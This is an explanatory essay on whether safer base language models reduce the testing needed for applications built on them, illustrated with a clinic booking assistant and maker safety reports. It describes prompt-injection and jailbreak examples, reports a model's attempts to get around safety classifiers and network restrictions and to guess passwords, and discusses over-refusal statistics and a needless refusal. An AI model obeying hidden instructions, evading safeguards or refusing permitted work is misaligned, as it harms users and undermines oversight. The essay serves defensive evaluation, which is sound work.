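# Do Safer Base Models Reduce the Need to Test the Applications Built on Them?

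## What the model maker tests and what the application builder changes

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting the next fragment of text, over and over, using patterns learned from an enormous body of existing writing. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, so few organisations do it. Most companies that sell an AI tutor or a customer service chatbot build it on a rented or downloaded model that somebody else trained.

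A model's maker tests it before release, with no particular customer in mind. An application builder then changes the model or adds other software around it, and releases the result to a particular group of users. Before deciding what to test again, the builder has to work out how far the maker's test results still apply to the application.

### From pretraining to release

Work on a model starts with pretraining, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network over weeks or months. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has not learned to follow instructions or to decline a request for help with a crime. Developers teach it both during post-training, which includes safety training. They show the model examples of good answers, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, typically alternating between training and testing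 until the results satisfy them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested two open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. OpenAI first filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, including, in particular, hazardous biological knowledge. In post-training, it taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests and resist attempts to get around a refusal. It also taught them to rank conflicting instructions by source, with the system message at the top and the output of tools, such as a fetched web page, at the bottom. It then tested the larger model, including versions that its staff had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, and released both original models.

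From here on, "base model" means the model as its maker releases it, including its safety training. Technical writers often use the term for the pretrained model, before any safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* introduces the term in that sense but later, in discussing release, uses it for the model that the maker hands over to others.

The builder usually gets a document about the model, but its contents vary a good deal. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a model card, the standard description page, but only 376 had fields specifically about safety. Those fields often held a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account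 of how anyone had tested it.

### What the builder adds

Suppose a clinic hires a software firm to build a chat assistant that books, moves and cancels appointments. The firm picks a base model and may fine-tune it on a few thousand old booking conversations to teach it how the clinic works. It writes a system prompt telling the model to stick to appointments and never give a diagnosis. It sets up retrieval, so that when a patient asks how to prepare for a blood test, the software finds the right leaflet and adds it to the text the model reads. It connects tools, perhaps the calendar and a text-messaging service, which makes the assistant an agent, able to act as well as talk. It adds safeguards, such as a check that stops one patient from moving another's appointment. Finally, it designs a chat window for the clinic's patients, some of whom are elderly or frightened, and a few of whom are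 under age.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can make it more or less safe, even when the training data are harmless. The other additions leave the weights unchanged but alter what the model reads, what it can do and who is using it. They can cause failures that no amount of safety training would have prevented. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a retrieval system can leak private data even when the base model is safe, because the software may fetch a document that the user has no right to see.

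*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, has the most useful vocabulary for keeping these layers apart. It defines a model as "a neural network trained to perform some behavior". A product is an application deployed for a particular use, through a user interface or a programming interface. A system is one or more products and their surroundings, including the monitoring, the engineering staff, the users and anything else in the environment that affects the outcome. At the clinic, the model is the network, fine-tuned or not. The product is the appointment assistant, with its prompt, leaflets, tools and chat window. The system also includes the receptionist who steps in when the assistant gets stuck, the person who reads the logs, the patients, and the calendar, which doctors are also editing.

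"Application" here means what Wang and colleagues call a product. Definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, while the Scale AI definitions would make ChatGPT a product. The distinction nearly disappears when a company sells direct access to a video model with nothing built around it, but the clinic's assistant is very different from that.

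### The measures

Researchers generally treat safety as the refusal of harmful questions, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), although newer work also evaluates whether the refusal is useful to the person who receives it. The basic measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports giving Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, 61 harmful coding requests ten times each. The model refused 84.3% of the time. Some makers instead report a harmless response rate, which also counts answers that steer the user somewhere safe without flatly declining.

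Over-refusal is the opposite failure, declining a harmless request. Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate questions about elections (0.33%). This rate has to be read alongside the refusal rate for harmful requests, because a model that declined everything would refuse every harmful request but also every request to book an appointment. A builder can't estimate one rate from the other, since over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests had practically no correlation (r = −0.032) across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). Over-refusal alone ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%.

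Some requests come from people who are trying to break the model. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to violate its safety rules, typically by the user: a patient talks the clinic's assistant into a role-play in which it writes a forged sick note. Prompt injection, in the sense used from here on, is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. A referral letter might carry a line in white text telling the assistant to send the day's patient list to an outside address. The patient who uploads the letter may know nothing about it. (Natanzi and Tang call this the indirect kind, and also count instructions that the attacker types in directly.)

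Testers summarise both kinds of attack with the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) invent an example in which one jailbreak method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. They argue that the first method is not necessarily better, because the two rates may measure different things. Wang and colleagues give the example of a team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops, and so reports a 100% failure rate. If the team also tried 99 jailbreaks that didn't work, it would report 1% for the same model with the same weakness.

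An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. Anthropic reports results from a prompt injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes. Given 15 tries, an attacker succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 83.2% of cases and against its successor, Haiku 5.5, in 7.1%. If every try had the same independent chance of success, 7.1% over 15 tries would correspond to about 0.5% per try. In practice, the chance varies with the kind of task. The 15-try figure for Haiku 5.5 was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% where the model operated a computer through its screen. The 24.4% figure is the relevant one if the clinic's calendar has no programming interface and the assistant must click through it.

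When a test produces thousands of answers, a judge model usually decides whether each one is harmful. To check political even-handedness, Anthropic has one Claude model answer 1,350 pairs of requests and another grade the answers. The judge's mistakes affect the result. If 50 answers in 1,000 are harmful and the judge misses 20 of them, the reported rate is 3% instead of 5%.

Each of these figures was measured on a particular configuration, and the maker's configuration often has little added to the model. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), researchers ran 11 models with no system prompt, filters or other safeguards, so any refusals came from the models' own training. That design is right for comparing models, but it leaves out everything the clinic's firm added. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations similarly test single prompts and responses, without the users or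 the interface.

A few makers report results for more than one configuration. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the harmless response rate is 96.34% with no system prompt and 98.54% on claude.ai, the company's chat product, which uses one. Over-refusal also rises, from 0.09% to 0.47%. The weights are the same in both settings, but the prompt may not explain the whole gap, because the first set of figures averages runs with and without step-by-step reasoning and the second includes only runs with it. The clinic's assistant matches neither setting, and Anthropic encourages outside developers to add safeguards comparable to its own prompt where users may include minors or bad actors. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card because other people would build the systems that use the model, and it warned that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections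 in its own products.

### Three claims that sound like one

"The new model is safer, so what we build on it needs less testing" is a natural thing for a builder to say. It contains three claims:

1. The base model is safer than its predecessor.
2. An application built on it is safer than it was before.
3. That application needs less testing.

A model's maker is well placed to test whether a new version is safer than the last. Sometimes it clearly is. Haiku 5.5 refused more harmful coding requests than Haiku 4.5 (84.3% against 66.6%) and helped with more of the sensitive but permitted ones (98.9% against 88.7%). Often the answer depends on the measure. Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.8 and over-refused less, but its harmless response rate without a system prompt was lower (96.34% against 97.46%). Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much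 more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Outside testers also see uneven results. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran models as agents through multi-turn scenarios and averaged the verdicts of four judge models. Some newer versions had lower attack success rates than older ones, but the size of the improvement varied between model families. A drop in refusals can also make versions harder to compare. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the newer GPT and Claude models refused less by default than their predecessors. The raters' scale put refusals in its least harmful category, so part of an older model's good score could reflect how often it had refused.

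The second claim is about a product, and safety engineers have long found that judgements about a part transfer badly to the whole. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. Car makers can assess a component apart from any particular vehicle, as a "safety element out of context". One of the three advised on such an assessment of a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, fit them only at the rear, or use some mixture. Covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has many more possible uses than a motor.

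A made-up example from the clinic shows how the second claim can fail while the first holds. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 malicious messages a year. The old assistant fell for 10% of them, but it could only read the calendar, so 100 people learned when a doctor was free. The new one runs on a model that falls for only 1%, but the firm also let it cancel appointments when it changed the model. Ten attacks succeed, and each wipes out a day's bookings, so patients are worse off than before.

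The third claim is of another kind again, because it concerns what the builder knows. An application can be safer than the one it replaced while its builder has less evidence of the fact, simply because nobody has yet tried the new combination of model, prompt and tools. To get from the first claim to the third, a builder needs at least these further premises:

- **Premise A:** the model improved on the failures that matter in this application. For the clinic those are things like disclosing another patient's appointment, and a better record on refusing weapons questions says little about them.
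- **Premise B:** the improvement survives the fine-tuning, the prompt and everything else the builder adds.
- **Premise C:** the application has not gained powers, data or users that raise the possible harm by more than the model's improvement lowers it.
- **Premise D:** the builder now knows enough about the application that the tests it plans to skip would probably not have changed any decision.

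The argument needs the first three premises to reach its second claim and the fourth to reach its conclusion. Any of them may be true in a given case. If the clinic swaps in a successor model and changes nothing else, Premise C takes almost no work to satisfy, and the firm can at least look up whether Premise A holds. Premise B is harder to satisfy because the old fine-tuning does not transfer. The firm has to train the new model on its booking conversations again, which produces a model the maker has never seen. Premise D can fail even when the others hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The firm cannot tell from better test results alone how wide that gap is at the clinic.

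## The argument that safer models need less testing, and the replies to it

Builders who test less because the model has got safer seldom write down why. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, offer an explanation in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Most of the field, they say, assumes that safety belongs to the model, and finds this so obvious that hardly anyone states it. Their essay is an attack on the assumption. The argument that rests on it deserves a fair statement first, and it has three premises:

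- Improvement: base models get safer from one generation to the next.
- Central repair: when a maker fixes a weakness in a base model, every application built on that model gets the fix.
- Generalisation: a model that has learned to behave well goes on behaving well in settings its maker never tried.

The conclusion is that makers should do most of the safety testing and builders can do less of it with each new model. There is also an economic case for this. If a thousand firms build on the same model and each spends two days checking whether it will write malware, together they spend 2,000 days learning something the maker could have told them. A small firm would probably also test less well than the maker, which has specialist staff and can look inside the model.

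The argument depends mostly on the premise about generalisation, because it is the only reason given for thinking that the improvement will last after a builder adds to the model. The other two premises establish only that the maker has a better model and that everybody can have it.

### How far prompt injection has fallen

The best evidence that models are getting safer concerns prompt injection. Almost any agent can encounter these attacks, and testers keep inventing new ones as models become resistant to the old ones.

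When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, an attacker who kept trying still had a good chance of success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. Rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92%. By July 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5, Gray Swan and its partners had a new benchmark of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. In that benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one try and 2.0% within 15.

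The two benchmarks use different attacks, so the numbers don't form a trend by themselves. But Anthropic also put Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, through the same tests. These are the results with no added safeguards and with step-by-step reasoning switched on:

| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Attacker succeeds within 15 tries | 5.5% | 2.0% |
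| Coding | Attempts that succeed | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding | Scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | Attempts that succeed | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Operating a computer | Scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Attempts that succeed | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Browsing the web | Scenarios broken at least once in 10 attempts | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

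The success rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 13 in coding and computer use, and by a factor of more than eight in browsing. Later, in September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5.5, released the same month, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported.

Part of the fall in the coding test may come from the test's design. Gray Swan's automated attacker learned its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the newest ones, which presumably favours the newest. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fall was just as steep in the computer-use test, where the attacker practised directly on the test cases.

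The results are worse when counted by scenario. With 200 tries, an attacker could still break about a third of the coding scenarios on Opus 5. Anthropic considers its tests deliberately favorable to the attacker, since real attackers don't know exactly what they are up against and every failed attempt might expose them. That seems right for an attacker targeting one clinic. It is less reassuring about instructions planted on a public web page, which, as Anthropic also warns, can affect any agent that reads them.

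Model makers also improve at different rates. In the July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hijacked within 15 tries 20.0% of the time, against 20.8% for the older GPT-5.5. The other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were hijacked 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. A firm that moved from GPT-5.5 to Luna would have got a newer model that was hijacked about twice as often on this test. Gray Swan's partners tested the non-Claude models as the public gets them, possibly with safeguards included, so comparisons between companies are rougher than comparisons within one. Anthropic also found its own Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than the earlier Opus 4.7.

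Better resistance to injection is also weak evidence that a model will avoid other failures. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on injection, but in the same comparison it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models tested as agents.

A safety score can also rise because it measures general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this in a few dozen models, all of them now old. They gave each model a single capability score by combining its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (the first principal component). This score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a rank correlation in which 100% means the same order.

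One of the benchmarks was MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades conversations on how well they suit human preferences. Researchers used it to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. Its correlation with capability was 78.7%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench tracked general ability more closely than a typical test of general ability did. Other safety benchmarks did not track capability, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would.

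This partly supports the improvement premise. If a safety score rises with capability, the next model will probably do better on it whether or not anyone worked on safety. But the added capability also makes the model able to do more damage. If a score doesn't follow capability, a builder can't infer anything about it just because a model is new.

### One repair for many applications

The premise that problems can be fixed centrally, in the base model, is true of some problems. When Anthropic made Opus 5 harder to hijack, every firm that moved to Opus 5 benefited without writing any code. Few application developers could have made that improvement themselves, especially those who pay for access to a model but can't change its weights.

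Other fixes are made in the application and leave the model unchanged. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic noticed that when the model tried to convince people with disordered eating that they were in danger, it calculated calorie totals and body mass index more often than earlier models had. Experts on eating disorders advise against drawing attention to such numbers. Anthropic changed the system prompt of claude.ai, which reduced the problem there, and encouraged outside developers to make similar changes to theirs. An outside developer who skipped testing because the model was described as safer would have had the problem without the fix.

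Applications built on the same model also share its faults. Safety engineers use the term "common mode failure" when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software design. McDermid and colleagues list these failures among the particular concerns in analysing complex systems. Wang and colleagues describe the equivalent for language models, a jailbreak that relies on a general principle and so works against many products at once. If 500 clinics use assistants built on one model, a line of white text that works against one assistant has a fair chance of working against most of the others.

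Engineers usually respond with redundancy and diversity, so that no single fault can cause harm. Anthropic does something similar in its browsing products with a setting called auto mode. One component checks incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic title but notes that this result holds only with auto mode on.

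The safer model contributed very little to that zero on this test. Auto mode had already cut the number of broken scenarios for Opus 4.8 from 81 to one, and the move to Opus 5 removed the last one. Browsing attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. A firm that builds a browsing agent on Opus 5 without comparable safeguards should treat the 3.70% figure as its starting point.

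Somebody who tests only the finished product may make the reverse mistake and credit the model with stopping attacks that a filter stopped. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing each safeguard both separately and in the finished product, since a strong one can hide a weak one's failures. The filter adds no protection if it catches exactly the same attacks as the model.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

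Safety training sometimes improves a model's behaviour on tasks that differ from those it was trained on. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though advising a person is a rather different task from deciding what to do oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

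The researchers also tried training on cases much like those in the test. Scores on the test went up, but separate audits showed no improvement.

This is the best support for the generalisation premise, but it also implies that a builder can't tell from an excellent score alone whether a model learned something general or was trained specifically for the test.

Seven months later Jack Lindsey gave a gloomier view in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two documents are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that certain kinds of training can carry over to certain tests, and Lindsey was describing what often happens in practice. But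 a builder deciding which tests to skip needs the premise to hold for its own application, and evidence that it sometimes holds is weak support for skipping them.

Results on attacks point the same way. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models trained to withstand jailbreaks in a single message stayed highly vulnerable to jailbreaks spread over several. Mythos 5 was easy to hijack in a browser, but only 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding, though the attacks also differed between the two settings. Anthropic doesn't appear to rely on generalisation. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The company still extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, and says the testing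 "still has limits".

### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would stand even if good behaviour generalised perfectly. Their main example is phishing. A phisher might send an email that mentions an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The text is that of an ordinary work email, and anything malicious is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. To be sure of not helping phishers, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, including marketing emails and genuine deadline reminders.

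They find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse, where each request looks innocent and may well be. A model can't tell whether an essay question is somebody's homework. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly need help with ordinary laboratory biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

The clinic has a small version of this problem. Suppose its assistant receives 1,000 messages a year asking when a named patient is next due in, and 20 come from people who have no right to know, such as a violent former partner. The messages read alike, so answering them all would expose 20 patients, and refusing them all would turn away 980 relatives and carers. A better-trained model would face the same choice with the same information, but a login that establishes who is asking would let even a mediocre model do well.

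A defender of the original argument could reasonably reply that capable models can infer a good deal from what they are told. In an example from Anthropic, a tester asked Opus 5 to write tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people. The model declined, explaining that the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. It spotted a harmful use of an innocent-looking request, but a teacher or comedy writer asking for the same thing would presumably have been refused too, which is the drawback Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

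Another reply is to supply the missing context. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, accepts that a model can't tell good requests from bad ones by their wording and proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could serve good or bad purposes. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it, and organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

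That arrangement is sensible, but it does little to support the idea that safety is a property of the model, because the two versions have identical weights and the company treats one as fit for the public and the other as fit for approved customers. At the clinic, the relevant facts about who is asking are in the patient records and the login system. Only the firm that connects these to the assistant can test whether the connection works.

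Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than their title suggests. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection. The best evidence for improvement is about prompt injection, so the two sides are to some extent discussing different risks. Opus 5's resistance to hidden instructions and the phishing example don't contradict each other.

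### Starting from the harm

Safety engineers have a different objection, about the order of work. A model's maker typically starts with what the model can do and asks whether any of it is dangerous. McDermid and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally start with a hazard, a situation that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. They then work backwards through everything that could cause it, down to a sticking valve or a failed resistor, and record these causes in a diagram called a fault tree. Engineers also work in the other direction, asking how the failure of each part would affect the whole system.

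At the clinic, one hazard is that a patient misses an urgent scan because the assistant cancelled it. This could happen because the model misread the patient's message, the calendar returned the wrong one of two patients called Maria Silva, a doctor edited the same slot a second earlier, or the text service failed to deliver the notice of cancellation. The maker's tests bear on the first of these causes, and a safer model makes only that one less likely.

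Engineers also worry about systems that cause harm while doing exactly what their designers intended. McDermid and colleagues trace this concern, the "safety of the intended function", largely to the arrival of self-driving vehicles. Suppose a man tells the clinic's assistant that he has had chest pains since breakfast and would like to see a doctor. The assistant books him the first free appointment, next Thursday, when it should have told him to call an ambulance. No component has failed and nobody has attacked the system. A refusal test wouldn't detect the problem, because the request is harmless and the assistant was right to help.

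On this view, the dangers that model makers list are not yet hazards. McDermid and colleagues give the example of autonomy. A model acting on its own might be doing harm, or it might be producing pictures of cats or looking for early signs of cancer, and an engineer can't assess the risk without knowing what the model is doing.

Engineers in this tradition don't repeat every test after every change. Historically, they have put most of their effort into the decision to deploy a system and have looked less closely at later updates. A fault tree helps them decide which tests to repeat, because it shows which causes a change could affect. If the clinic adopts a new model and leaves the calendar connection alone, the firm has no new reason to think the calendar will mix up two patients, but it does have reason to check that the new model still asks for a date of birth before choosing between them.

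Wang and colleagues, at Scale AI, take a similar position on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They want testers to start from a specification of what a particular product should and shouldn't do, then try to make the product break those rules. Scale AI sells testing, so it would gain from this advice, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. They argue for this approach mainly because products need different and even contradictory behaviour. A tool that helps novelists plan stories might be right to allow violence and sex, while one that teaches children maths might not. If a new model is stricter about violence, the maths tutor gets better but the novelists' tool gets worse, and no single safety score could reflect both changes.

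They also point out that a safe model can become dangerous when a builder connects it to a payment service, puts it in an interface designed to keep people talking, or sets it to work with other models that are safe on their own. For example, an agent may do no harm when it creates and saves a sensitive image, and its email tool may work properly, but the agent causes harm if it emails the image to the wrong person. Testing the image generator and the email tool separately would miss this.

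The maker's work is still relevant. Wang and colleagues think a product's specification should derive from the model's, adjusted for the product's tools, users and local law. When a product is little more than direct access to the model, the two specifications should be much the same, so a builder can rely heavily on the maker's results.

### Which harms belong to the model

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about law and AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks they make several important points and some mistaken ones. In his view, some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place of use. He thinks deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach are unhelpful.

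The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and say that aligning models is not useless. They also ask where one can judge whether an AI is safe, while O'Keefe asks the slightly different question of where one should intervene to make it safer. A builder can agree with both. Training Opus 5 to resist hidden instructions was an intervention on the model that worked, but the clinic still has to examine its own product to learn what a successful attack could do there.

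O'Keefe's view fits best where the output is wrong no matter who asks for it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an example. A model needs no context to refuse it, so a builder can learn most of what they need to know about this risk from the maker's tests, as long as later fine-tuning hasn't weakened the refusal. Makers can also add some of this protection earlier by filtering the pretraining data.

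Accidental offence belongs in the same group. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, credit training on human feedback with largely solving the problem of chatbots insulting unsuspecting users. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would produce bigotry about Muslims when given an innocent opening phrase. A builder who picks a well-trained model today gets all or nearly all of that improvement and can spend time on something else.

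Deliberate misuse is more complicated, because how much a model's refusals help depends on the attacker. Narayanan and colleagues argue that someone with even a small budget can pay to have an open model's refusals trained away, so refusals are no defence against a serious criminal. But a teenager who wants to generate bullying messages uses a finished product, where the model's refusals work alongside the product's settings and monitoring, so none of these has to be perfect.

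How easily hidden text fools a model depends largely on the model itself, so an upgrade can make many applications less vulnerable to prompt injection. The damage a successful attack can do depends on the data and tools that the builder has connected. Narayanan and colleagues compare a plain chatbot to a social media site, where one bad post rarely does grave damage, and an assistant with access to someone's email to ordinary software, where a single breach may be irreversible. They call it "extremely dubious" to treat alignment as the main line of defence for the second kind. They wrote that when models were far easier to hijack, but a model that follows 3.70% of hidden instructions while browsing still shouldn't be trusted with a patient database without other safeguards.

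The harms at the far end fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view almost completely. Examples are a phishing email, a homework essay, and an appointment disclosed to a former partner. A builder learns almost nothing about these harms from a better refusal rate, and has to test the checks it has put around the model.

### How a safer model can bring more risk

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but also wrote that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. *Section 4a*, an online summary of that part of the card, quotes both statements and explains that the model acts badly less often but can do more harm when it does, because it is more capable.

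Mythos Preview isn't the only such case. Anthropic judged the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 to be very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, although Sonnet 5 was much better than its predecessor at refusing malicious coding requests. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment for Opus 5.5 as low, one step worse, even though Opus 5.5 had record audit scores. That rating came from a wider review of the company's models, so capability may not be the only reason for it.

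In the clearest example, adding a less well-aligned model may have made a system safer. Anthropic tested an arrangement in which safety classifiers, small models that screen requests, pass some of Opus 5's requests to the older Opus 4.8. The combination scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of alignment, because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer overall, since Opus 4.8 is less capable.

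Risk also depends on how much work people give a model, and a more reliable model tends to get more of it. Suppose the clinic's assistant takes 1,000 risky actions a month, such as moving or cancelling appointments, and gets 1% of them wrong. That makes 10 failures. The firm switches to a model that gets only 0.1% wrong, is delighted, and sells the assistant to more clinics, until it is taking 20,000 risky actions a month:

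1,000 × 1% = 10 failures

20,000 × 0.1% = 20 failures

The failure rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the number of failures has doubled. Failures increase whenever the volume of risky actions grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. Here, that happens above 10,000 risky actions a month.

The result is worse if the firm also relaxes its supervision. Suppose receptionists used to confirm every change and caught nine in ten mistakes, so only one a month reached a patient under the old model. If the firm decides that the new model no longer needs checking, all 20 of its monthly mistakes will reach patients.

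The same arithmetic applies to very low rates. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. An early version guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. These incidents appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean nearly 100 in every million.

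Twenty failures a month may still be an improvement. Receptionists handled the other 19,000 appointments before the assistant took them over, and if they got 0.5% of such changes wrong, they made 95 mistakes a month. Whether the assistant is better then depends on the kind of mistakes each makes. A receptionist who cancels the wrong appointment will probably find out when the patient complains, and will be more careful for the rest of the day. An assistant acting on a hidden instruction could cancel forty appointments before staff hear about the first one.

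## Reading the model maker's safety report

The clinic's firm needs a failure rate to estimate how many mistakes its assistant will make, and at the start the only rates it has come from the model's maker. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is 212 pages long, but few of the percentages in such a document describe anything like an appointment assistant, and the firm has to find the ones that do.

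In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety results the way scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. For example, researchers might find less of a protein in treated cells and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But they measured only the amount of protein present, and the cells might have produced as much as before and broken it down faster.

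Anthropic's engineers write in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Each test checks whether the model did the right thing given a specific input, and none of Anthropic's inputs included the clinic's prompt, leaflets or calendar.

### Which configuration did the maker test?

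Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show most clearly that a score applies to a particular configuration of a model. Like the 5.2 versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are one model with two sets of safeguards. The names don't reliably show which configuration Anthropic tested. In parts of the system card, "Fable 5.1" means the model with its full safeguards, but for the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic ran the model without its production safeguards. Where that chapter distinguishes the names, "Mythos" means the model with no system prompt and "Fable" means the model with the prompt from claude.ai. Some of the chapter's tables also list results with no prompt under Fable's name, so the column headings are a better guide.

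These are some of the results for the one set of weights:

| Test | What the figure counts | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single messages | Harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Legitimate requests, single messages | Refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child safety, conversations | Appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | Appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% |
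| Elections, conversations | Appropriate throughout | 90% | 88% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 reasons step by step in both settings. The prompt made a large difference in conversations about suicide and a negligible one in conversations about elections.

The models' safety ranking also depended on whether they were tested with no system prompt or on claude.ai. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of the four models that Anthropic tested both ways. On claude.ai, its rate was within a hundredth of a percentage point of the highest, and Opus 5 had the lowest. A firm could easily pick the wrong model if it relied on results from a setup unlike its own.

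Anthropic writes its claude.ai prompt with the model's known faults in mind. Its reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief. Before launch, Anthropic added language to the prompt to steer the model away from this, which partly solved the problem. The clinic's prompt is about appointments and has no such language, but a patient cancelling an appointment might mention that they no longer see the point of coming. For that conversation, the 60% figure is a better starting point than the 94%, although it has a margin of error of 14 points and nobody knows how an instruction to stick to appointments would affect it.

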